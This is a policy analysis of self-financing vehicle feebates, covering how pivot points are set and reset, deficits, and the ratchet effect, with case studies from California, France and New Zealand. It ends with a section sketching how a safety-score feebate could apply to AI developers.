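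|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in California's emissions (million tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | – | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| Mainstream small cars, share of sales | 27.6% | 28.9% | 29.6% | 30.6% |
| Pickups, share of sales | 10.0% | 9.9% | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| SUVs, share of sales | 27.2% | 26.5% | 26.6% | 25.6% |
| Mainstream American brands, share of revenue | 27.9% | 27.5% | 27.1% | 26.9% |
| Mainstream Asian brands, share of revenue | 39.2% | 41.6% | 42.1% | 42.2% |

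Better technology cut average emissions by about 2.4 g/mile between 2011 and 2020 in all three versions. The total cuts differ because of buyers switching models, which a single pivot point encourages most. Its total cut was 14 g/mile, compared with 10 g/mile for the size-based version.

The size-based version moves the least money, with fees averaging about $700 and rebates about $600. It also harms buyers the least, as measured by what they would pay for the cars they want. But the single pivot point produces the largest net benefit once the researchers include the fuel savings that buyers ignored.

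That ranking depends on the assumption that buyers consider only three years of fuel savings. When the researchers assumed instead that buyers valued fuel savings over a car's whole life, manufacturers beat the emission standards without any feebate, and adding one made little difference.

The team also interviewed six manufacturers. Four preferred a straight-line schedule, and three of those wanted a single pivot point. One said it had improved a model to qualify for Canada's rebate, the sort of response that Canada's stepped schedule rewarded. Two others said the Canadian scheme had led to a lot of gaming and little technical change.

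### The warning about frequent adjustment

Of the five feebates that Bunch and colleagues reviewed, those in Canada, France and the Netherlands were meant to be revenue-neutral, but all three paid out more than they collected. Denmark and Norway had no such goal, because their feebates were part of taxes that raised general revenue. The researchers concluded that a government would struggle to keep a feebate neutral without a clear way to adjust it often, but warned that frequent adjustment could make the feebate less effective because buyers and manufacturers would not know what to expect. They suggested that governments might need to plan over a longer period, as France had done with its five-year timetable.

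France is a poor model for this because its timetable was too slow to prevent large deficits. The warning also applies less to a straight-line feebate than to one with steps, because a manufacturer can still rely on the straight line's reward for each gram of emissions it removes, wherever the pivot point moves. Resetting a stepped feebate can eliminate the reward for an improvement that the manufacturer has already paid for.

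The researchers noted that a state could adjust the pivot point more often if manufacturers, instead of individual buyers, paid the fees and received the rebates. The public may need convincing under either arrangement, since participants in the study's focus groups doubted that anyone could manage a feebate well enough to keep it revenue-neutral.

### Setting cutoffs by rank

Jenn and Sperling proposed a feebate for California that ranks cars and light trucks separately by fuel economy. In each group, buyers of the least efficient 15 percent pay fees, buyers of the most efficient 15 percent receive rebates, and buyers of the 70 percent in between do neither. The table shows the cutoffs based on 2015 sales.

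| Position in the ranking | Payment | Cars (mpg) | Light trucks (mpg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst 5% | fee of $2,500 | below 25.9 | below 19.1 |
| Next 5% | fee of $1,500 | 25.9–31.5 | 19.1–23.4 |
| Next 5% | fee of $500 | 31.5–33.2 | 23.4–24.6 |
| Middle 70% | nothing | 33.2–42.5 | 24.6–31.2 |
| Next 5% | rebate of $500 | 42.5–47 | 31.2–33.9 |
| Next 5% | rebate of $1,500 | 47–71 | 33.9–36.4 |
| Best 5% | rebate of $2,500 | above 71 | above 36.4 |

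The scheme balances because each fee has a matching rebate for the same number of vehicles. Out of every 100 vehicles, fees on 15 total $22,500, and rebates on another 15 total the same amount. The totals match however far apart the best and worst vehicles are, so officials don't need to know the fleet average.

A pivot point set at the average is more sensitive to vehicles with very high or very low emissions than one set by the percentile rule. If 5 of every 100 buyers switch from a hybrid that emits 150 g/mile to an electric car, the average falls by 7.5 g/mile. At a rate of $20 per g/mile, a straight-line feebate then has to raise fees or cut rebates by $150 on every vehicle to stay in balance. Under the percentile rule, if those hybrids were already among the best 5 percent, nobody's payment changes, so the five buyers gain nothing from the scheme by switching to electric.

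Ranking cars and light trucks separately can favour a light truck over an equally efficient car. At 32 mpg, a car buyer pays $500 and an SUV buyer receives $500.

The percentile rule balances exactly only if the cutoffs come from the same year's sales, which officials don't know in advance. If they use the previous year's cutoffs and vehicles improve, too many buyers qualify for rebates and too few pay fees. For example, if 6 percent of vehicles ended up in each rebate bracket and 4 percent in each fee bracket, the state would lose $90 per vehicle sold. To prevent this, Jenn and Sperling suggest raising the previous year's cutoffs by about 1.46 mpg for cars and 1.54 mpg for light trucks, though they note that the right amount varies by percentile.

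In their figures for earlier years, the cutoffs changed by very different amounts from year to year. Between 2011 and 2012, the cutoff for the best 5 percent of cars rose from 57.5 to 70.6 mpg. Raising every car cutoff by 1.46 mpg that year would have left five of the six too lenient, and the scheme would probably have lost money. Between 2013 and 2014, the same increase would have made five of the six too strict, because two cutoffs didn't move and one fell. Under the percentile rule, officials don't have to forecast the average, but they still have to forecast how the best and worst vehicles will change.

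The rule also stops working once electric cars are common. Ramji and colleagues put electric cars' share of California's new vehicles at 26 percent in 2023. If all of them count as zero-emission, officials cannot pick out the cleanest 15 percent. Officials could rank electric cars by electricity use, but some would then earn no rebate.

Jenn and Sperling wanted the state to adjust the scheme every year to account for improvements in vehicles and changes in demand and petrol prices. Because the scheme involved fees, the legislature would have needed a two-thirds vote to approve it. If the law contained the percentile formula, officials could presumably update the cutoffs without another vote.

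### Using emission standards as pivot points

An emission standard already leads manufacturers to run something like a feebate of their own. Bunch and colleagues show this mathematically in their model. A manufacturer that has to meet an average target does best by raising the prices of its dirtier cars and lowering those of its cleaner ones, according to the formula

price change = internal rate × (car's emissions − car's target)

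The internal rate is the value to the manufacturer of being allowed one more gram of emissions. A manufacturer that only just meets its target has average emissions equal to the average target, so its price increases and price cuts cancel out across all the cars it sells. If it meets the target easily, the internal rate is zero and it doesn't need to change its prices.

A government that uses the standard as its pivot point doesn't have this protection, since its rate stays the same whether or not manufacturers meet the standard. If they beat it, the government pays out more in rebates than it collects in fees.

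Ramji and colleagues modelled a national feebate that they say states such as California could adapt. They based its pivot points on federal targets. The target for 2024 was 40.6 mpg, or about 218 g/mile, so fees start at 220 g/mile. The pivot point then moves every two years, to 200 g/mile in 2026 and 130 g/mile by 2032. A published timetable like this gives manufacturers years of notice and can be set without estimating the fleet average.

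These pivot points are much stricter than the average. More than half of the new vehicles sold in 2021 emitted over 300 g/mile. But the pivot point only marks where fees start, and a petrol car below it gets nothing because only electric cars earn rebates. The rebates are fixed amounts, and the balance depends mostly on the size of the fees and rebates.

In one version of the scheme, every new car is electric by 2035. With rebates of $3,750, fees bring in $97.2 billion between 2024 and 2035, just above the $96.1 billion cost. If 40 percent of recipients get $7,500 instead, the cost rises to $134.5 billion and the scheme runs $37.3 billion short. Matching the pivot points to the stricter federal standards adopted in 2024 raises revenue by only 6 percent. Keeping the original pivot points but increasing the lowest fee from $2 to $8 per gram raises revenue to $140.1 billion, enough to cover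 the higher cost.

The revenue figures are probably too high. Ramji and colleagues assume that petrol and diesel vehicles will keep their 2021 mix of emissions, even though the fees encourage buyers to choose cleaner ones and federal standards push manufacturers to improve them. French officials seem to have made a similar mistake in their forecast for 2008. A pivot point tied to a federal standard also depends on the federal government keeping that standard.

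In *Sustainable Incentives for Accelerating the Zero Emission Vehicle Transition*, a policy brief based partly on this work, Ramji and Fulton (2024) recommend fees that rise with every gram of emissions, so that manufacturers can't exploit steps in the fee schedule. They also recommend tiered rebates that steer buyers towards zero-emission cars. They would adjust the scheme periodically and study the market before choosing between a single pivot point and a zero band.

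### Rebates without fees

Unlike Canada, which ended up with fees and no rebates, California offered rebates without new fees. In the mid-2010s, its Clean Vehicle Rebate Project paid buyers $2,500 for a battery-electric car and $5,000 for a fuel-cell car, using money from the state's carbon market and existing vehicle fees. The state set aside $75 million for the 2015–16 financial year, and the Air Resources Board found that the project needed another $55 million.

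Fulton, Schiffman and Tal (2016), in *Equity Impacts of Fee Systems to Support Zero-Emission Vehicle Sales in California*, looked at how fees on other new vehicles could pay for the rebates. They started from a rebate bill of $200 million a year and worked backwards to the fee:

average fee = total rebates ÷ number of vehicles that pay

The fee came to about $140 per vehicle, or 0.5 percent of the average price. In the simplest version, buyers of the dirtiest vehicles paid $210. Since rebates were fixed and every new vehicle without a rebate carried a fee, the scheme needed no pivot point, only a forecast of how many people would claim rebates. The fee would still have to rise as electric cars spread. Fulton and colleagues estimated that it would average more than $500 by 2025 if zero-emission cars and plug-in hybrids made up 15 percent of sales.

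California did not adopt these fees. According to Ramji and colleagues, the share of electric cars sold in the state that received a rebate fell from about 75 percent in 2014 to 45 percent in 2018 and 10 percent in 2022. The rebate project closed in November 2023.

By then the state was relying more on a sales mandate. Its 2022 rules required zero-emission vehicles to make up 35 percent of new sales for the 2026 model year and 100 percent by 2035. The mandate needs no pivot point or fund, but Ramji and colleagues warned in 2024 that its legal basis was weak and that a change in politics could reverse it.

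## Rules for moving the pivot point and their effect on effort

Unlike a sales mandate, a self-financing feebate needs a rule for moving its pivot point. The rule affects how large the deficits are and how much notice manufacturers get of changes. Some rules also weaken a manufacturer's reward for making its cars cleaner.

### Four rules compared

Take the country from the earlier examples, with a million new cars a year and a rate of €20 per g/km. The fleet average falls from 143 g/km in year 1 to 136, 130 and 125 in the next three years. Each gram between the pivot point and the average is worth €20 million. The scheme balances in year 1, and after that officials follow one of four rules:

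- set the pivot point at last year's average
- forecast this year's average, here by subtracting 5 grams from last year's
- follow a path announced in year 1, here 5 grams lower each year
- make the same forecast, but lower the pivot point further to repay any debt

The table shows the pivot point under each rule, with the government's gain or loss in brackets, in millions of euros.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
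|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual fleet average | 143 | 136 | 130 | 125 | |
| Last year's average | 143 (0) | 143 (−140) | 136 (−120) | 130 (−100) | −360 |
| Forecast | 143 (0) | 138 (−40) | 131 (−20) | 125 (0) | −60 |
| Announced path | 143 (0) | 138 (−40) | 133 (−60) | 128 (−60) | −160 |
| Forecast corrected for debt | 143 (0) | 138 (−40) | 129 (+20) | 124 (+20) | 0 |

Last year's average is the easiest pivot point to calculate and the hardest to dispute, but using it loses the government money every year that cars improve. The total loss is the rate times annual sales times the improvement since year 1, or €20 million × (143 − 125) = €360 million. That is less than half of the €760 million the government would lose by leaving the pivot point at 143.

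The forecast and the announced path both assume that the average falls by 5 grams a year. The forecast does better because officials base it each year on the latest actual average. On the announced path, errors add up, and by year 4 the pivot point is 3 grams too high. France's original timetable had this weakness.

Under the fourth rule,

pivot point = forecast average − debt ÷ (rate × expected sales)

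German and Meszler recommend the same rule in words, with the new pivot point set according to the expected improvement in cars and the fund's balance or debt. The debt at the end of any year then equals only that year's forecasting error, because the pivot point has already recovered any earlier debt. In the example, the debt is €40 million after year 2, €20 million after year 3 and nothing after year 4. This assumes that officials know last year's average and the fund's balance on 1 January, which late claims and slow payments make unlikely.

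Repaying a large debt quickly is hard on buyers. Suppose the government sets the pivot point at last year's average in year 2, loses €140 million, and wants all of it back in year 3. Even with a perfect forecast of 130 g/km, the pivot point has to be 130 − 7 = 123 g/km. A buyer of a 130 g/km car would receive €260 in year 2 but pay €140 in year 3. Of that €400 change, €260 comes from catching up with the average and €140 from repaying the debt. If the government spread the repayment over four years, the pivot point would be 128.25 g/km and the fee €35.

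Schroten and colleagues offer similar choices in their simulation tool. By default, the tool adjusts the pivot point each year to observed changes, the option they consider least likely to leave a shortfall. But the tool calculates the pivot point from the improvements it simulates, while officials have only last year's sales figures. In the example, that delay makes annual adjustment the most expensive of the four rules.

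The tool also includes a trigger. In the guide's illustration, officials wait two years after the fleet average falls to 1 percent below the pivot point, then lower the pivot point by 6 percent. In the four years above, the average would pass the trigger in year 2, and the pivot point would stay at 143 until year 4, when it would drop to 134.4. The government would lose €588 million. The delay gives manufacturers time to prepare, but a single 6 percent cut is too small to match cars' improvement of more than 12 percent.

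The tool normally allows only manual changes to step schedules. Schroten and colleagues think it is very difficult to move a set of steps while keeping the scheme revenue-neutral.

### Balancing accounts

Since no forecast is perfect, a scheme needs a balancing account, a fund or credit line that carries surpluses and deficits from one year to the next. Its size should depend on how wrong the forecast could be and how long a reset takes:

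credit needed = rate × annual sales × possible error in grams × years until a reset takes effect

If the forecast in the example could be off by 4 grams, and a reset takes effect a year and a half after the first warning, the account needs €120 million.

Like the reserve in California's DRIVE+ bill, such an account suits temporary swings, but it can also hide a permanent gap between fees and rebates for a while. A loan with fixed repayment dates, or a rule that officials must start a reset once the debt passes half the limit, forces a decision while there is still money left.

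### Paying rebates only from fees already collected

A government can rule out debt by paying rebates only from fees it has already collected. In the example, the first year's fees of €222 million would pay for the second year's rebates. If the pivot point were still 143 g/km, buyers would claim €288 million, and if claims came in evenly, the fund would run out in early October. The buyer of a 110 g/km car would get €660 in September but nothing in November.

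The government could instead pay everyone 77 percent of the rebate, which is €509 for that car. But it wouldn't know the percentage until the end of the year, too late to influence what people buy. Either way, the treasury passes the risk of a bad forecast to buyers. The scheme also has to begin with a year of fees and no rebates, which would make it very hard to argue that it isn't a tax.

### Changing the rate instead of the line

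Lowering the rate is a poor substitute for moving the pivot point. With the pivot point at 143 and the average at 136, halving the rate from €20 to €10 per gram halves the deficit to €70 million, but it also halves the reward for every gram saved, and the deficit disappears only when the rate is zero.

Officials could change only the fee rate or only the rebate rate. In year 2 of the example, fees come to €148 million and rebates to €288 million. The table shows three ways to close the gap.

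| | 110 g/km car | 140 g/km car | 180 g/km car | Gap between cleanest and dirtiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | rebate of €660 | rebate of €60 | fee of €740 | €1,400 |
| Pivot point moved to 136 | rebate of €520 | fee of €80 | fee of €880 | €1,400 |
| Fee rate raised to €38.92 | rebate of €660 | rebate of €60 | fee of €1,440 | €2,100 |
| Rebate rate cut to €10.28 | rebate of €339 | rebate of €31 | fee of €740 | €1,079 |

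Changing only one rate is politically attractive because nobody who expected a rebate ends up paying a fee. However, it makes a gram worth more on one side of the pivot point than on the other, and the difference grows with every correction. It also makes the rate harder to predict, and the rate is what a manufacturer most needs to know when designing a car several years ahead. RMI argues that carmakers design for the rate and care much less about the pivot point, particularly if they deal with the government directly. If so, moving the pivot point does less damage than changing the rate.

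### New Zealand's Clean Car Discount

In a 2021 cabinet paper, New Zealand's Ministry of Transport described NZ$295 million of the funding for the country's feebate as a revolving credit facility to cover month-to-month differences between rebates paid and fees collected. The transport agency had ten years to repay it, but only had to make payments when the scheme was in surplus. If the credit ran out, rebates would stop, and buyers who missed one would not get it later.

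The loan soon went towards a lasting gap between fees and rebates instead of timing differences. In mid-2022, when the monthly deficit was already growing, the transport minister, Michael Wood, told the NZ Herald that fees and rebates were approaching parity and that the loan would cover the cost in the meantime.

In January 2023 the Ministry of Transport (2023) warned Wood that the money would run out in February or March. It proposed releasing NZ$40 million it had reserved for administration, and gave him three further options: suspend rebates, lend the scheme about NZ$300 million more, or grant it the same amount.

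The default was to suspend rebates, and officials explained the damage this would have done. Three months of charges had raised NZ$41 million, which might pay for only one month of rebates. During a suspension, buyers of high-emission vehicles would have kept paying charges while nobody received a rebate. Dealers could have been left with clean cars that nobody wanted to buy until rebates resumed, and a rush of purchases might then have emptied the fund again. A rule that protects the treasury so harshly isn't very credible, because ministers will look for almost any way to avoid using it.

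The New Zealand Ministry of Transport said it acted late partly because it updated its payment records every month but its forecasts only every one to two years, and the transport agency used a separate model. Officials could see early on that the scheme wasn't balancing, but they gave the review a low priority because the fund didn't seem close to empty and they didn't want to disturb the market. The credit line had removed the pressure to reset the scheme, much as France's deficit account had.

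Wood lent the scheme another NZ$100 million and tightened it from July 2023. The emissions limit for new vehicles to earn a rebate fell from 146 to 100 g/km, and charges began at 150 g/km instead of 192. The ministry's figures show how this affected some popular new models that had not changed.

| Vehicle | Emissions (g/km) | Before July 2023 | From July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any battery-electric car | 0 | rebate of NZ$8,625 | rebate of NZ$7,015 |
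| Toyota Corolla hybrid | 98 | rebate of NZ$3,573 | rebate of NZ$1,840 |
| Hyundai Kona hybrid | 101 | rebate of NZ$3,418 | nothing |
| Toyota RAV4 hybrid | 121 | rebate of NZ$2,387 | nothing |
| Suzuki Swift petrol | 130 | rebate of NZ$1,923 | nothing |
| Toyota RAV4 petrol | 162 | nothing | fee of NZ$1,265 |
| Ford Ranger pickup | 232 | fee of NZ$2,645 | fee of NZ$5,290 |

Rebates started at NZ$1,725 for a car emitting exactly 100 g/km, so the Kona missed out by 1 g/km. If people kept buying the same vehicles, the ministry expected the share that paid a charge to rise from about 31 to 52 percent.

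The ministry had first recommended waiting until December. The association of new-vehicle importers wanted eight or nine months' notice because its members settle orders with overseas factories years in advance. Some customers had already waited months for a vehicle and would face a higher charge when it arrived. Importers of used cars buy at auctions, mostly in Japan, and could adapt much faster. But the ministry estimated that smaller increases starting in December would have required a loan of NZ$350 million instead of NZ$100 million.

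The deficit shrank. According to the Ministry of Transport's cabinet paper *Ending the Clean Car Discount Scheme* (2023), the scheme had paid NZ$537.2 million in rebates and collected NZ$269.3 million in charges by the end of October 2023. Subtracting the totals for the end of 2022 shows that rebates exceeded charges by about NZ$64 million over those ten months, or roughly NZ$6 million a month. Officials had expected at least three times that under the old settings. The totals don't separate the months before and after July, so some of the improvement may only mean that the forecast was too pessimistic.

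In NZTA's final accounts, rebates are NZ$80 million higher than at the end of October, and fees only NZ$28 million higher. The new government had promised to end the scheme on 31 December, which gave buyers of electric cars a reason to hurry and buyers of pickups a reason to wait. Late processing of older claims may explain part of the jump in rebates.

Over its life, the scheme paid 192,100 rebates averaging about NZ$3,200 and charged 128,300 fees averaging about NZ$2,300. The average fee would have had to be about NZ$4,800 to cover the rebates. Taxpayers provided NZ$337.1 million, just over half of all spending including administration. When the scheme ended, NZ$64.3 million of the credit was unspent.

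### Why New Zealand repealed it

The incoming transport minister, Simeon Brown, told cabinet the scheme should end because it was losing money and was unfair to people who needed a pickup but had no affordable clean option. The coalition had already promised the repeal, so the deficit was at most part of the explanation.

The two complaints also conflicted. Cabinet had balanced the scheme mainly by raising fees on dirty vehicles, and after the reset a pickup buyer faced a fee of NZ$3,680 to NZ$6,900. The ministry had considered exempting the more efficient diesel pickups, which would have cost NZ$12 million to NZ$22 million a year, but cabinet refused.

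The scheme lost some support because of the short notice. Early in 2023, importers of new vehicles strongly wanted it to continue for several more years. By the time of the repeal, the Ministry of Transport reported that vehicle importers generally supported ending it, and that after the July reset many had faced losses on vehicles they had ordered under the old rules. Brown had a reason to stress the importers' support for repeal, and importers of used cars had opposed the scheme all along. Still, the losses are plausible, since the ministry had predicted them before the reset.

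Further resets would have reduced the rebate on new electric cars. The Ministry of Transport modelled it falling to NZ$4,600 in 2025, NZ$2,300 in 2027 and NZ$1,150 in 2029, with charges on every petrol and diesel vehicle from 2027. Officials doubted that such small rebates would be effective or necessary. That judgement omits the fees, which would still have made electric cars cheaper relative to petrol ones.

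Officials estimated that the repeal would add 1.1 million to 2.2 million tonnes of CO2 by 2050. They also put the lost fuel savings at $138 million and the saving on car prices at $177 million, according to RNZ's *Scrapping clean car discount cost $138m in fuel savings*.

### How much of the reward a manufacturer keeps

The pivot point cancels out when a buyer compares two cars, but it may not cancel out for a large manufacturer, because the manufacturer's own improvement lowers the fleet average and therefore the pivot point for all its cars.

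Suppose a manufacturer sells a share s of all new cars. It cuts the average emissions of its cars by one gram, and its competitors change nothing. The fleet average falls by s grams. If the pivot point tracks the current average exactly, it falls by s grams too. For each of the manufacturer's cars,

change in payment = rate × (−1 − (−s)) = −rate × (1 − s)

so the manufacturer keeps only rate × (1 − s) for each gram. With a quarter of the market in the example, it sells 250,000 cars. Cutting one gram from each is worth €5 million at a rate of €20. But the pivot point drops by a quarter of a gram, which takes back €5 per car, or €1.25 million. The manufacturer is left with €3.75 million, or €15 per car. Its competitors sell 750,000 cars and pay €5 more on each, which adds up to the same €3.75 million.

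A manufacturer with 2 percent of the market keeps €19.60 of the €20. One with half the market keeps €10, and a monopolist keeps nothing, because its fees and rebates always cancel out.

If officials use last year's average instead, the pivot point adjusts a year late. The manufacturer keeps the full €20 in the first year and rate × (1 − s) in each later year. The delay therefore costs the government money but slightly increases the manufacturer's reward.

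If each manufacturer instead has its own pivot point, set at its own result from the year before, a permanent one-gram cut earns €20 in the first year and nothing after that, because the pivot point has then dropped by the full gram. The table shows the total undiscounted reward per car over five years for a permanent one-gram cut made in year 1.

| Rule for the pivot point | 2 percent of the market | 25 percent of the market |
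|---|---|---|
| Path announced in advance | €100 | €100 |
| Last year's fleet average, or a forecast based on it | €98.40 | €80 |
| Forecast corrected for debt | €98 | €75 |
| Current fleet average | €98 | €75 |
| Manufacturer's own result last year | €20 | €20 |

Correcting the pivot point for debt cancels the manufacturer's first-year advantage in the second year. The manufacturer's unexpected improvement puts the fund in debt, so the next pivot point has to be lower to recover the money. A manufacturer with a quarter of the market keeps €20 per car in the first year, €10 in the second and €15 in each later year.

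The rule can determine whether an improvement is worth making. Suppose a better gearbox saves one gram and adds €12 to the cost of every car, or €60 over the five years for one car a year. A manufacturer would fit it under any of the rules that use the fleet average or an announced path. It would not fit it if its target were its own past result, because it would spend €60 to earn €20.

These calculations hold prices and sales constant. When the pivot point falls, every new car becomes more expensive by the same amount, so manufacturers can probably pass much of the increase on to buyers. A large manufacturer would then keep more than rate × (1 − s). The formula is best read as a worst case, which isn't very bad in a market with many manufacturers.

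### The ratchet effect

Economists first studied this problem in planned economies. A factory manager who beat this year's production target could expect a higher one next year, and so had a reason to limit output. Weitzman's *The 'Ratchet Principle' and Performance Incentives* (1980) treats the manager's choice as a trade-off between the reward for better results now and harder targets later. Economists call the loss of incentive the ratchet effect because the target moves easily in only one direction.

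The same trade-off can be worked out for a manufacturer with its own pivot point. Suppose that each year the pivot point moves by a fraction a of the gap between the manufacturer's latest result and its latest pivot point. If the manufacturer makes an extra effort that saves one gram for one year only, it earns the full rate at once. The pivot point is then lower by a grams the next year, a × (1 − a) the year after, and so on. Discounting those later losses at an interest rate i leaves

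net reward = rate × i ÷ (i + a)

At an interest rate of 5 percent and a rate of €20, the manufacturer keeps €6.67 if the pivot point closes a tenth of the gap each year, and €1.82 if it closes half. If it closes the whole gap, the manufacturer keeps €0.95, which is about a year's interest on the €20. Under that rule, the manufacturer would have little reason to make an effort it had to renew each year, such as discounting its cleanest cars.

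A manufacturer also gains from having higher average emissions in the year that sets its first target. If it sells a few more large cars that year, every gram it adds to its average raises its first pivot point by one gram, which makes the target easier to meet. With a common pivot point at the fleet average, a manufacturer with 2 percent of the market would have to raise its own average by 50 grams to move the pivot point by one gram.

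The problem arises because the government has incomplete information about firms. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, by Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, assumes that a firm knows more about its production possibilities than the planner does. The planner learns from the firm's results and revises the scheme accordingly. This is sensible for the planner, but if a firm expects the revision, it will be careful about what its results reveal.

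The evidence that people hold back in this way is mixed. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) reports experiments in which employers could respond to high output by demanding more or paying less. Workers held back substantially when there was no competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated the effect. A carmaker can't easily switch to another government's feebate, so it is in a weaker position than a worker with other offers.

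*The Ratchet Effect*, a study of managers that used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found, however, that managers who performed well tended to find the next year's target easier rather than harder, especially where long-term commitments were more credible. Companies seem able to avoid the ratchet effect if managers trust them not to respond to good results by setting harder targets. A government has more trouble earning that trust because a later parliament can change the rules.

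### Comparing firms with each other

The usual remedy is to base a firm's target on other firms' performance. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) considered regulated monopolies, such as local utilities, which have little reason to cut costs if the regulator lowers their prices to match. He proposed setting each firm's price according to the costs of identical firms elsewhere. A firm that cuts its own costs then keeps the savings, and each firm chooses the socially efficient amount of cost-cutting. Shleifer compares this with Medicare, the American health programme for older people, which pays hospitals according to the type of case they treat.

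A feebate with its pivot point at the fleet average preserves most of the incentive to cut emissions. It falls short only because each manufacturer's own cars count toward the average, so a manufacturer that cuts their emissions also lowers its pivot point. Officials could instead set each manufacturer's pivot point at the average of all other manufacturers' cars. The manufacturer would then keep the full rate for every gram it cuts, whatever its market share.

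Fees might no longer equal rebates, though. Suppose one manufacturer has half the market and averages 120 g/km, and two others have a quarter each and average 140 and 160 g/km. Under a common pivot point of 135 g/km, fees equal rebates. If each manufacturer's pivot point is instead the average for the other two manufacturers' cars, the largest receives €300 million and the others together pay only €200 million. If the largest manufacturer had the highest average emissions, the government would make a surplus. Officials would need another adjustment to restore the balance. The extra incentive probably would not justify this complication unless one or two firms dominated the market.

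Shleifer's method also works for firms that differ, as long as the regulator can observe the differences. For cars this would mean adjusting for size or class, which has the drawbacks already described.

Setting the pivot point by comparing manufacturers can also give them a reason to collude when the scheme must balance. Each manufacturer gains by improving, but if all improve by the same amount, none gains anything from the scheme. Four equal manufacturers that each cut 10 grams would have paid for the technology and received nothing in return, so they would save money by agreeing not to improve. Such an agreement would be illegal in most countries and hard to keep secret among a dozen carmakers, but easier to arrange among three or four. An announced path avoids this incentive because the pivot point moves at the same speed whatever the manufacturers do.

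### Predictability and balance

An announced path for the pivot point therefore gives the best incentive, while setting it from a forecast corrected for debt best balances fees and rebates. How much certainty to give up for that balance depends on what a reset changes for buyers and manufacturers.

German and Meszler's main objection to annual resets, which Schroten and colleagues share, is that a worse deal on an unchanged car may be difficult to explain to customers. But the reason is simply that other cars have improved and this one hasn't. The size of the change probably matters more than the explanation. With a straight-line schedule and a reset of 5 grams, the buyer in the example loses €100, which is small compared with the ordinary movement of car prices, whereas the New Zealand buyer of a petrol Swift lost NZ$1,923 in a day.

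Resetting the pivot point of a linear feebate doesn't change what manufacturers gain from cutting each gram of emissions, but resetting a schedule with thresholds does. According to RMI, Honda retooled its Fit and Civic to qualify for Canada's $1,000 rebate in the 2008 model year, and the rebate ended in March 2009. Moving the threshold by a few tenths of a litre could also have ended the rebate for these cars.

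The level of the pivot point still matters to importers, because an importer may hold hundreds of vehicles whose prices are about to change. This is a reason to prefer frequent small resets to rare large ones, even though rare resets sound more stable. A government that waits until the fund is nearly empty has to make a large change at short notice, as New Zealand did.

Large resets also encourage people to buy early. RNZ reported New Zealand's new settings on 2 May 2023, two months before they took effect. The next day, Ingham Driven's *The Clean Car Discount in 2023* (2023), a notice published by a car dealer, urged customers to buy before July and save thousands. The notice doesn't show how many people did so. Anyone who bought a Ford Ranger before the deadline saved NZ$2,645, and the fund lost the same amount. Under a straight-line schedule, a 5-gram reset saves every early buyer the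 same €100, so it brings some purchases forward without favouring particular models.

Longer notice costs the government money, and it can estimate the amount in advance. In the four-year example, suppose officials had to announce each pivot point a year earlier, forecasting two years ahead by subtracting 10 grams from the latest known average. The pivot points for years 3 and 4 would be 133 and 126 g/km instead of 131 and 125, and the government would lose an extra €60 million, or €30 per car sold. Manufacturers would get a full year's warning of every reset. The cost seems reasonable, provided the government arranges the credit in advance and spreads the repayment over several years.

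## How a moving safety pivot point for AI developers could be computed

A feebate for AI developers could use the same formula as one for cars, with a safety score in place of grams of CO2. No published proposal seems to work this way, and the four-developer scheme below is only an illustration. It makes the big assumption that someone can measure AI safety well enough to base large payments on the result.

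### Proposals that come close

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, but none of the 34 is a feebate or a levy on a safety score.

The closest design is the insurance scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024). The government would insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers, and would charge a fee, based on estimated risk, for every training run above a certain size. Trout recommends returning the money to the industry by topping up what developers give to safety research, with larger top-ups for projects that several developers support. Under the standard version of the matching formula, a project that received $1 million from each of four developers would end up with $16 million in total, while one that received $4 million from a single developer would get no top-up. The scheme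 is a refunded levy, but every developer pays, and the refund doesn't depend on how safe a developer is.

Reti and Weil (2026) propose in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* that investors cover the losses from an AI disaster in exchange for a yearly payment from developers. Each developer would pay a base rate plus a surcharge tied to a "Catastrophic Risk Index". Safer developers would pay less, but none would receive money.

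*Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, proposes tax credits for safety research and incentives for people who buy secure AI products. The government would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers, but it would spend that money on public safety work rather than on rebates for their safer rivals.

Several proposals offer rewards but charge no fees. ZEW, a German economic research institute, suggests fixed payments for reaching verifiable safety milestones, and AI Frontiers' *Catalytic Regulation* favours tax credits and government purchasing. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2025) proposed a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research, available only to developers that spend more than they did the year before. That baseline would create a ratchet effect, because a developer that raised its spending once and then held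 it steady would qualify for only one year.

*AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) suggests a deposit that a developer gets back with interest if its model causes no safety issues within a set period. This would work for common harms, but if the harm is a rare disaster, even careless developers would nearly always get their deposits back.

The closest proposal to a moving pivot point is a reader's comment on *Data Taxation*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The reader suggests a levy on new models in proportion to how far they exceed a size threshold that would move with the most advanced model of the day. However, the threshold doesn't account for safety, and models below it earn no rebate.

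A feebate would combine fees with rebates and so avoid a drawback of using either alone. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), fines and subsidies both increase spending on safety, but fines cut profits and subsidies need public money. The model covers everyday failures such as toxic output and bad advice, but not catastrophic risk.

### What to charge

A separate charge on each model would be hard to run. Gemini 4 Neon, which Google released in November 2026, was the company's "fourth model in just seven weeks", according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). With a flat charge per model, a developer that released four small updates would pay four times as much as one that released a single large model with the same score. Charging each developer once for the whole year avoids this. It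 also fits Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses.

The charge still has to grow with the size of the developer. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, say that a corrective tax should apply to a quantity that is observable, close to the harm, and possible for the taxpayer to reduce. Computing power meets the first condition fairly well. Trout would measure it as the number of calculations in a training run multiplied by an efficiency factor, which a government agency would estimate. But a levy on all computing power would also apply to the computing developers use for safety research.

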